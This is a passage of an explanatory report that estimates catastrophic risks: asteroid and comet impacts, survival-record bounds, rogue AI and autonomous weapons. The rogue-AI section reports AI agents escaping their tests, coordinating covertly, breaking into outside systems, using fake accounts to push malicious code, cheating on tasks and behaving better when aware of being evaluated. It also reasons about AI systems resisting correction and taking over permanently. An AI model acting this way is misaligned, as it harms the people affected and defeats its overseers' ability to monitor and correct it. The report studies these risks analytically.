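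Baum objects to the focus on extinction because a smaller impact could presumably bring down civilisation, and smaller impacts are more frequent. If a 1 km asteroid is enough to cause collapse, the average chance is about 1 in 5,000 per century. If it takes a 3 km asteroid, the chance is 1 in 100,000. Astronomers know the frequency of impacts to within a factor of two or so for most sizes, but raising the threshold from 1 km to 3 km lowers the estimate by a factor of 20.

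Baum also describes how a small asteroid could cause a global catastrophe. Every few years or decades, an asteroid explodes in the atmosphere with the force of a nuclear weapon. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an impact led to some kind of military reaction, and suggests that a government could mistake a future impact for an attack and respond with nuclear weapons. The asteroid's size would then matter less than where it exploded and how tense international relations were at the time. Baum does not estimate how likely this is.

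### What human survival says about natural risks

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ask how high the total risk from natural hazards could be, given that humans have survived until now, rather than estimating each hazard and adding them up. Their method has the advantage of including hazards that nobody has thought of.

Let m be the chance that natural causes wipe out humanity in any one year, and assume that it stays constant. As with the 100-year flood, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − m)^T, which is very close to exp(−mT) when m is small. A high m would make long survival very unlikely, so a long record of survival is evidence against a high m.

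The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species as well as modern people, is about 2 million years old. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues look for the value of m at which surviving that long would have had only a 10% chance:

exp(−m × 2,000,000) = 0.1
m × 2,000,000 = ln 10 ≈ 2.3
m ≈ 1 in 870,000 per year.

The upper limit is about 1 in 8,700 per century, because any higher annual risk would make the actual record less than 10% likely. The true risk could be far below this limit, and Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets is more than a hundred times lower. The 10% does not mean that there is a 90% chance that the true risk is below the limit, because calculating that chance would require knowing how plausible each value of m was before looking at the record.

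The limit depends on the starting date and the cut-off. Modern humans, *Homo sapiens*, have existed for at least 200,000 years. With the same 10% cut-off, that period gives an annual limit of 1 in 87,000. A cut-off of one in a million gives a limit of about 1 in 14,000, which is almost certainly safe. The 2-million-year figure is the most optimistic of the three, and one reason to be wary of it is that most species in the genus died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that the typical human-like species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps.

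This calculation is subject to observer selection, because only a species that has survived can do it. If it takes a species hundreds of thousands of years to develop science, every species that studies its own past will find a long record of survival, however dangerous its world was. The record might then be due to luck and provide almost no evidence about the risk.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested four models of how a species comes to study its own past. In the simplest, it depends on a single chance event, such as a mutation that makes complex language possible. If this event takes a million years on average but extinction usually comes within a thousand, nearly all such species die out first. In the few that succeed, the event happened unusually early, typically within about a thousand years. Scientists in those species would look back on a short past, so humanity's long past is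 still evidence that the risk is low. In this model, correcting for observer selection raises the limit by less than a factor of two, however rare the event is.

The objection succeeds if science always takes a fixed time to develop. If it always took 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record would be evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because biological and cultural change involves so much chance. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This counts against a fixed timetable, though it doesn't prove that science could have arisen equally early.

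Baum accepts that humanity's long record of survival makes frequent, unsurvivable natural disasters unlikely. But he objects that the calculation assumes a constant risk, even though the people exposed to it have changed. Early humans had no power grids or world food trade to lose, so they could have survived many impacts large enough to bring down modern civilisation. Future humans might even be easier to wipe out, for example if nobody knew how to grow food when civilisation collapsed.

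The same formula gives only a weak limit for civilisation, because its record is short. Civilisation in any form is about 10,000 years old, so with a 10% cut-off the annual limit is about 1 in 4,300, or 2.3% per century. If the relevant record is the 200 years or so since industry began to spread, the annual limit is 1 in 87, which is too weak to be useful.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their limit covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen. They add that if modern conditions had pushed a natural risk to more than twice the limit, most of that risk would come from those conditions. Their paper is about natural extinction, while the other is largely about collapse, so the two are less opposed than they first appear. Which matters more depends partly on how likely people are to recover from a collapse.

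Researchers can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts without relying on the survival record. Baum agrees that this frequency has been roughly constant throughout human history. His objection applies to the other factor, the chance that an impact causes a collapse.

### Deflection, and the comets it may miss

An asteroid on a collision course may need only a small push if people find it early enough. Salotti notes that shifting it by about 12,000 km, roughly the width of the Earth, would in theory turn a direct hit into a miss. Changing its speed by about 4 centimetres per second would produce that shift over ten years. With one year's warning, the change in speed would have to be about ten times as large.

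NASA tested one way of doing this in September 2022, when its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about 33 minutes. ESA's Hera spacecraft reached the pair in November 2026, and its first images showed that one side of Dimorphos now has a crater the size of a stadium, while other areas look unchanged.

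DART showed that a spacecraft can hit a small asteroid and measurably change its motion, but it did not demonstrate a defence against asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation. An asteroid 1 km wide has nearly 300 times the volume of Dimorphos, the one DART hit, so the same crash would barely change its speed. For larger objects or shorter warnings, Willis and colleagues describe setting off a nuclear device a few hundred metres from the surface, which would vaporise some of the rock and push the rest away. Nobody has tested this. Gentler methods, such as using a spacecraft's gravity to tug the asteroid, need decades.

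A deflection mission could take several years to design, build and launch, and none is ready. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February, after a talk by NASA's planetary defence officer, that humanity had no way to deflect asteroids it had not yet found. Deflection technology could in principle also steer a harmless asteroid towards the Earth, although Baum thinks anyone wanting to do harm would have easier ways to do it.

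Comets are harder to defend against. Many spend most of their time far beyond the planets, where astronomers cannot see them, and then approach at high speed. Willis and colleagues expect only a few months to a few years of warning for many of them, which is probably too short for a deflection mission. They estimate that, overall, a comet impact is less than 1% as likely as an asteroid impact.

That share was negligible before the asteroid search began, but it has grown since. Suppose comets made up 1% of the original danger from large objects. Astronomers have since removed about 95% of the asteroid danger and almost none of the comet danger. Comets would then account for about a sixth of what remains. The true share could be higher, because comets tend to be larger than asteroids and the 1% figure covers impacts of all sizes.

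Salotti estimates the chance that a comet 100 km wide will hit the Earth within a hundred years. He assumes that about 1.5 such comets cross the Earth's orbit, that each returns every 165,000 years, and that each has a 2.4-in-a-billion chance of hitting the Earth every time it returns. The expected number of returns in a hundred years is 1.5 × 100 ÷ 165,000, or about 0.0009. Multiplying this by the chance of a hit gives about 2.2 in a trillion. Salotti calls the figure of 1.5 comets very approximate.

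### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A result of 2.2 in a trillion is correct only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg take up this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper prompted by safety assessments for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They argue that the probability of a disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed).

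A published risk estimate usually gives only the first probability on the right-hand side. When that number is extremely small, the second term can be much larger. The flaw in the estimate might be a mistaken theory, a model that leaves something out, or an error in arithmetic.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the giant comet calculation has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and that the true risk in that case is 1 in a billion. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in 100 billion to the total risk, nearly five times Salotti's figure. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change the total, so checking it with an independent method would improve the estimate more.

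Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years at an annual extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, to show how implausible a fixed timetable for science would be. They give the chance as 1 in 200 million, but the correct figure, exp(−20), is about 1 in 485 million. The error does not affect their conclusion, because either number is small enough to support it.

Ord's asteroid estimate is much less sensitive to this problem. If there is a 1% chance that the survey results are badly wrong, and the danger in that case is still 1 in 6,000, the chance of an impact this century rises only from 1 in 120,000 to about 1 in 100,000. It is reasonable to conclude that the risk from the giant comet is very small, but nobody can say whether it is a few in a trillion or a thousand times that.

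## Rogue AI: a probability with no past cases behind it

No AI system has permanently escaped human control, so researchers have no past cases to count, as they can count craters from asteroid impacts. People who estimate the risk break it into steps, judge how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which assigns a probability to each premise of an argument that ends in existential catastrophe. Carlsmith puts less weight than some earlier writers on very sudden jumps in AI ability, and more on whether AI systems would seek power. A simplified version has five claims:

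1. AI systems come to exceed human ability in the skills that confer power.
2. Training gives some of these systems goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Those systems have reason to resist correction.
4. People fail to notice or stop them.
5. The result is permanent.

### Skills that confer power

An AI system would not have to be better than people at everything. Carlsmith's list of relevant skills, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reproduces, covers scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.

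The best support comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems on tasks that skilled people have also done. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that the system completes half the time. In March 2025 it was about an hour for the best systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers and was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

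The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their exact lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Because horizons double so quickly, an error of that size shifts the date at which they reach any given length by only about four months.

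A more serious objection is that a computer can check the answers to most of these tasks. Developers improve AI systems largely by rewarding successful attempts, which is easy in coding and mathematics but hard where success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm. METR included some tasks where success is harder to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests for AI, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Political and military strategy probably have more in common with these tasks than with coding.

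Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that the systems complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If horizons on real work were doubling as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would mean that real work lags behind benchmarks by about eighteen months. Naam finds that the horizons in OpenAI's data are growing more slowly than the extrapolated ones, so the lag could be much longer.

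AI systems now help to build their successors. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Readers cannot check the central estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result still surprised well-informed people. For example,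 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects of several weeks. As of late 2026, then, the claim about skills is close to true for software and unproven for strategy, and it has better evidence than any of the other four claims.

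### Goals nobody intended

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than by writing a goal into it. So the system may learn a goal that merely coincided with that behaviour during training. If developers reward it for passing tests, for example, it may learn to pass them by any means available, including cheating.

Something like this happened in 2026 with AI *agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by operating software themselves. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had communicated and cooperated with one another beforehand. OpenAI and METR later investigated together and found that training had taught the agents to cheat on tasks and to coordinate,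 according to *Outside Auditors Open Up OpenAI's Agent Escape* (Linford, 2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. A separate case involved a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

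None of this proves that the systems had goals of their own, because an agent can break rules in order to finish the task it was assigned. Anthropic took roughly this view of its incidents in a letter to Congress, blaming the faulty set-up "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later walked the letter back. A faulty set-up cannot explain the AISI case, because the testers had deliberately turned on internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used fake accounts in that case to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

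There is now good evidence that training can produce harmful behaviour that developers did not want. There is much less evidence that it produces lasting goals, which the rest of the argument depends on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across most situations is "very unlikely" in its models. Its reasons include experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, as well as its assessment of the current models. The company is less confident about models that misbehave only in particular settings, and concedes that such cases may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

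### Reasons to resist correction

An AI system is usually less likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if someone switches it off or retrains it to pursue a different one. So a system that plans ahead has a reason to avoid both.

The strength of a system's reason to resist shutdown depends on how likely it is to be switched off and how likely it is to be caught resisting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if left alone, and a 20% chance of being switched off first. If it cooperates, it has a 72% chance of reaching the goal. If it resists, it avoids shutdown unless its operators catch it, in which case they certainly switch it off. Resisting is then better for the system only if its chance of being caught is below 20%. When supervision is good, even a system with the wrong goal does best by cooperating.

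This is reassuring about closely watched systems, but it also makes their good behaviour weak evidence of how they would behave unsupervised. Another objection is that the argument assumes a system whose goals extend into the distant future. A system that aims only to finish its current task gains little by resisting a correction scheduled for next month. Developers can also train systems to accept correction, though this training could go wrong like any other.

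The claim that AI systems would resist correction still rests mainly on reasoning about what a capable planner would do. The incidents of 2026 give it some support, because agents got round limits and deceived people, but getting round a limit to finish a task is different from fighting to keep a goal. METR's president testified in September at a Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026), but the incidents were not rogue AI in the stricter sense used here, because people could still stop and correct the systems.

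### Noticing and stopping a rogue system

The developers' record of noticing trouble is mixed. The attack on Hugging Face took OpenAI by surprise, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Anthropic found three incidents when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work, but it missed a fourth, from January, until August. METR and the research group Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny, although OpenAI has since patched those that affected the working system.

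Optimists can point to the same events. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its security tests, and OpenAI said in August that it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. If weak systems fail visibly before strong ones exist, people will have chances to learn from the failures.

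That depends on the failures staying visible. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it would elsewhere. Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up to the AISI incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. If it was awareness, the improvement could disappear in real use. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

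A mistaken belief about being tested can also make behaviour worse. Claude entered real computer systems after its testers had told it that everything was simulated. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is grading it, or recklessly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Unless researchers know which effect is larger, they cannot easily tell whether a test makes a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

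METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk claims are the most useful outside evidence. In May METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from an earlier model automating research was very low, but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's Risk Report. They also thought the company was probably right that the risk from hidden bad goals was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing.

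The October reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to safeguards or training. That reason will stop applying as the models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research, but still rated their catastrophic risk as low. A few days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing progress it expected rather than progress it had observed.

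Anthropic's own case also depends heavily on severe hidden misalignment not arising. If a model did have it in most situations, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

Humanity might lose control for a while and then regain it. The main reason to expect a permanent loss is that a rogue system able to beat people at their strongest would afterwards face weaker opponents and have more resources. It would also not age, and it could copy itself. But AI systems currently depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Several rogue systems might also fight one another, or one might make a serious mistake. Nobody has direct evidence about which of these factors would decide the outcome.

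Killing everyone would make the loss permanent. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considered whether AI could do this through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and concluded that causing extinction by any of these routes would be very hard. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, called pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom. The RAND study supported research on AI safety, mostly where it would be worthwhile for other reasons, and advised against pausing AI development as a precaution.

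Critics reply that a system far more capable than its human analysts might not use any of the three routes those analysts considered. They also object that controlling a population does not require killing all of it. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI system that had taken control could cause extinction later by any means, however slow.

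The Dutch example supports the critics' view that a takeover requires little killing, but not that it would be permanent, since the occupation ended five years later. But it ended because armies came from outside the country, and after a worldwide takeover there would be no outside armies to intervene. Killing everyone may be very hard, but permanent loss of control may still be possible, so RAND's conclusion and the critics' can both be true.

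### Sudden takeover and gradual loss of influence

The five claims are easiest to picture as a sudden takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this *decisive* risk, in which one overwhelming event kills humanity or permanently ends its prospects. It also describes *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller harms that do not look existential eventually pass a critical threshold together.

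*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that ordinary incentives could gradually reduce human influence, without a hostile AI system or any single breakthrough. Companies now need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have practical reasons to consider what people want. If AI did most of the work and provided most of the revenue, those reasons would weaken. Each decision to hand another task to AI might make sense for the organisation making it, but together these decisions might leave people unable to change course.

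The gradual route to losing control does not require AI systems to have unintended goals or resist correction, and every system might do just what its owner asked. This route therefore falls outside the definition of rogue AI, although the final loss could be as great. It would also be harder to detect, because there might never be a day when someone could say that control had been lost.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption needs an argument, because the advance depends on investors, power grids, chip factories and stable governments. If the accumulating harms damaged these, they might also slow the AI systems down. However, institutions could work well and still ignore what people want. It is also unclear why no government would reverse the process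 after its early effects became unpopular. The answer would have to be that reversing it would put a government at too great a disadvantage against competing countries and companies, and there is little evidence on this.

### Multiplying the five claims

The table below gives three sets of invented probabilities for the coming century. Each figure is the probability that a claim is true if all the claims above it are true.

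| Claim | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds people in skills that confer power | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Some systems have unintended goals | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Those systems have reason to resist correction | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| People fail to notice or stop them | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| The result is permanent | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| All five | 1.3% | 4.0% | 9.7% |

In the middle column, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04, or 4%. Lowering every answer by ten percentage points changes the result to 1.3%, and raising every answer by ten points changes it to 9.7%, more than seven times as high. Few people could defend a ten-point shift as a real difference of opinion, so two analysts could have no strong disagreement about any claim in the argument and still reach very different results.

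Some people object to the method because they think long chains bias the answer downwards. Most people are reluctant to give any uncertain claim a probability above 80% or 90%, so adding steps nearly always lowers the total, and an analyst can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Five steps at 80% each give a total of 33%, and ten give 11%.

People also tend to forget that each probability assumes the earlier claims have come true. Suppose an analyst thinks the lower and higher columns are equally likely to be right. The correct total is then 5.5%, the average of the two columns' totals. Averaging each row first gives the middle column, whose total is 4%. The totals differ because each claim that comes true is evidence for the higher column. By the time the first four have come true, and AI systems have evaded every attempt to stop them, the higher column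 is almost five times as likely to be right as the lower one, so the chance of permanence should be about 57% rather than the middle column's 50%.

A chain also leaves out every other route to the same result. If gradual loss of influence added an independent 2% chance, the total in the middle column would rise from 4% to 5.9%.

These objections show how a chain of probabilities can give too low an answer, but it can also give an answer that is too high. Someone with no idea about any of the five claims might put 50% on each and arrive at 3%, which looks like a finding but contains almost no information. If one of the claims is close to impossible, 3% is far too high. The answer also depends on which outcome is broken into steps. An analyst could instead list everything that has to go right for people to stay in control, multiply those probabilities, and conclude that safety is unlikely.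 Writing out the steps is useful mainly for showing where two people disagree, and much less for establishing the total probability.

### A degree of belief without a count

The 4% in the table is a degree of belief. So was the 2.8% chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth, but astronomers calculated that from tested laws of motion and measurements with known errors. Nobody knows how far off a judgement that AI systems would resist correction is likely to be, and there is no second method to check it against.

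Counting recent incidents does not give the chance that a more capable system will one day escape for good. It is unclear even what to divide by to get a rate. The rate was 21% (nine of 43 runs) in one demanding test with internet access on and safeguards off. It was about 1 in 120 million (four incidents in 481 million) across transcripts that include many kinds of work in which a break-in was never likely.

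Humanity's long survival puts a limit on natural risks, but it is hardly any help in estimating the risk from rogue AI, because agents that can work alone for an hour or more have existed for only about two years. For a period that short, the survival calculation with a 10% cut-off, (1 − m)² = 0.1, gives an upper limit of 68% on the annual risk. Even that assumes the risk has been constant, but today's agents can do far more than those of two years ago.

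## Autonomous weapons: mass killing and threats to civilisation

Armies already use weapons with some autonomy, so researchers can observe more about them than about rogue AI. They know much less about what such weapons would do in very large numbers, or whether they could bring down civilisation as well as kill many people.

### Where the definition draws the line

An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so a weapon that only flies itself to a target a person has chosen does not qualify. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites United Nations guidance that defines the term in nearly the same way.

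A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person chose its target, even if the pilot can no longer call it off. For example, a pilot might pick out a vehicle on a screen before jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone might then follow that vehicle by itself for the last few hundred metres. If the drone lost the vehicle and picked another, it would be an autonomous weapon.

Automated air defence is harder to classify. For decades some warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to react. In automatic mode these guns meet the definition, but few people object to them, since they mostly shoot at missiles and the crew is watching. A system is a borderline case if its crew approves each shot but relies on the computer to identify the target. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American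 Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. Its crew had little time to decide and fired, killing both airmen. The Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon, because a person made the decision, but that person added very little to the computer's identification.

A weapon that loses contact with its owner and keeps attacking after a ceasefire meets only half of the definition of rogue AI. Nobody can correct it, but it is still pursuing the goal its owner gave it.

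Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Their claim that the drones are not yet widespread is fairly credible, because campaigners have an incentive to stress how far such weapons have spread. Outsiders would find it hard to check, because a drone's wreckage rarely shows whether a person chose its target.

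More limited autonomy is common in Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in March 2025 that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for drones under manual control. Most of the drones with autonomous navigation follow a target, such as a vehicle, that a pilot has chosen.

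The Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that several countries also use *decision support systems*, which analyse data and advise commanders. These systems are not weapons, but a commander who approves their suggestions without checking them is in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

### Russell's scaling argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because they are scalable. A million rifles need about a million people to fire them, and a million remotely piloted drones need a great many pilots. If the weapons need no operators, the size of an attack depends on how many the attacker can obtain, so a small group could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon does. Some attackers might be more willing to use them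 than nuclear weapons, because they would leave buildings standing, spread no radiation and let the attacker choose which kinds of people to kill.

Estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima run from about 70,000 to 140,000. An attacker could kill that many people with autonomous weapons only if the weapons were cheap, made in huge numbers, and able to reach their victims and get past any defences. The attacker would also have to expect to escape punishment, or not care about it.

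The premise about cost has the best support, since small armed drones in Ukraine cost as little as several hundred dollars each. But the cost of an attack also depends on what share of the weapons kill someone. If, to use invented numbers, each weapon cost $500 and one in ten killed one person, killing 100,000 people would take a million weapons and cost $500 million. Many governments could afford that, but hardly any terrorist group could.

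Production on this scale is possible, since Ukraine made roughly 2 million drones in 2024. But Ukraine was at war and had many manufacturers and a large supply of imported parts. A small group could not build such an industry unnoticed, so it would probably have to get its weapons from a state. Russell and thousands of other researchers warned in a 2015 open letter that armies would mass-produce autonomous weapons, which would then reach the black market and become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow. The danger from small groups therefore depends heavily on how many weapons governments stockpile and how well they guard them.

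In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian airbases with 117 drones that it had smuggled deep into the country. The attack showed that defenders can be surprised, but President Zelensky said it had taken about a year and a half to prepare and had used a separate operator for each drone. Full autonomy would have removed the need for operators, but the drones would still have had to be smuggled in. An attack with a million weapons would require delivering more than 8,000 times as many.

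Defences against drones have a mixed record. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones and decoys at Ukraine, whose air force reported stopping 747 of them, or 92%. The attack killed a handful of people. But those drones were mostly aimed at buildings and infrastructure rather than individuals, and Ukraine had spent three years preparing. An unprepared city would do worse. Jamming, one of the cheaper defences, also does little against a weapon that needs no radio link, which is one reason armies want autonomy.

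Attackers can sometimes hide their responsibility. After drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities in September 2019, the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the attack, while the American and Saudi governments blamed Iran. Buying, storing and moving a million weapons is much harder to hide. An attack small enough to stay anonymous would probably be too small to match a nuclear weapon.

Sceptics reply to Russell that logistics and countermeasures will still limit swarms. Autonomy removes one bottleneck, the supply of pilots, and leaves the others in place. This is a good reply for small groups, at least for now, but a weaker one for states, which can solve the logistics and may be attacking people who have no defences. States could already kill on this scale with bombs and artillery, so autonomy mainly gives them a cheaper and more selective way to do it, with fewer people involved who might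 object.

### Beyond mass killing

Even if every premise held, the result would be a massacre rather than the end of civilisation. Killing a tenth of humanity, a common threshold for a global catastrophe, would take about 8,000 attacks that each killed 100,000 people. Autonomous weapons don't multiply as a virus does, so an attacker has to supply more of them to kill more people.

Autonomous weapons and related military AI are more likely to threaten civilisation indirectly. Fighting between major powers could escalate without either side intending it. AI in nuclear warning and command could contribute to a mistaken launch. A ruler with enough of these weapons might also no longer need soldiers' consent. The first two could lead to a war fought with other weapons, which is why Ruhl (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, calls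 these technologies "threat multipliers". Ruhl argues that public debate and existing efforts have concentrated on humanitarian concerns and a formal ban and neglected these strategic risks.

### Unintended escalation

If two rival navies had automated weapons systems watching each other, one system could mistake a routine manoeuvre for an attack and fire, and the other could return fire within seconds. Ships would be sinking before either government heard about it, and neither side would know whether the other had meant to start a war. With human crews, several minutes might have passed between shots, giving an officer time to hesitate or an official time to make a telephone call.

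Rajan and Badman (2025) list unanticipated escalation, poor reliability in unfamiliar environments and the erosion of human oversight among the new risks of weapon systems that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. These problems can make one another worse. A war between two major powers would be an unfamiliar environment for everyone's systems, and rivals cannot test in advance how their secret software will interact.

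Drones may also reduce escalation, because nobody dies when one is lost. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the idea with national security professionals, who escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. But governments may also send drones where they would not risk a pilot, which would lead to more incidents, and nobody knows whether this outweighs the somewhat lower danger of each one.

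A RAND wargame gives some support to the fear about speed. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes the game, in which people played the United States, China and other countries in a future Asian crisis where autonomous systems were common. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Because this was a single game, it shows that such escalation is plausible but provides almost no evidence of how often it would happen.

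Researchers can run far more games if language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, take the part of the players. Rivera and colleagues tested five models this way in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. All five models showed some escalation, often in patterns that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races but rarely used nuclear weapons.

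Newer models were no more restrained in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. No model ever chose to give way, but full-scale nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare.

As a forecast, 95% is absurd, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 despite dozens of crises. Either the models are far more aggressive than real leaders, or the game pushes its players towards escalation. To tell which, researchers need people to play the same game. Lamparth and colleagues made such a comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using 214 national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed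 but differed in particular choices, and the models could be more aggressive. This suggests that the models' own tendencies add to the escalation, but not enough to explain a figure like 95%.

All three experiments with language models tested AI as a national decision-maker rather than as an autonomous weapon, so they are better evidence about AI advisers than about autonomous weapons. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or Peril?*, expects AI to change how leaders think about, prepare for and decide on war, and Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, are also concerned with decisions about whether to use force. A slight bias towards escalation in AI advisers could matter a good deal if leaders on both sides consulted them during the same crisis.

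### AI in nuclear warning and command

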